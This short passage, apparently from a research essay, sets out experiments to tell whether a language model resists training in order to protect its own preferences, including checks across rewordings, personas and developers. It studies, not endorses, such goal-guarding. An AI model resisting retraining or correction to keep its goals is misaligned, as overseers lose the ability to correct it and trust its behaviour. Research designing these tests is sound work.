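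Experiments can help separate these explanations. If a model is protecting a particular preference, it should resist training that would weaken that preference but not training that would strengthen it. It should resist more when the threatened preference is stronger, and it should still resist when the situation is reworded or when it is playing a different character. Finding the same pattern in models from several developers would show that it does not depend on one company's methods. Even then, an attempt to protect a goal might fail, so an experimenter would still have to train the model and check whether the goal remained.
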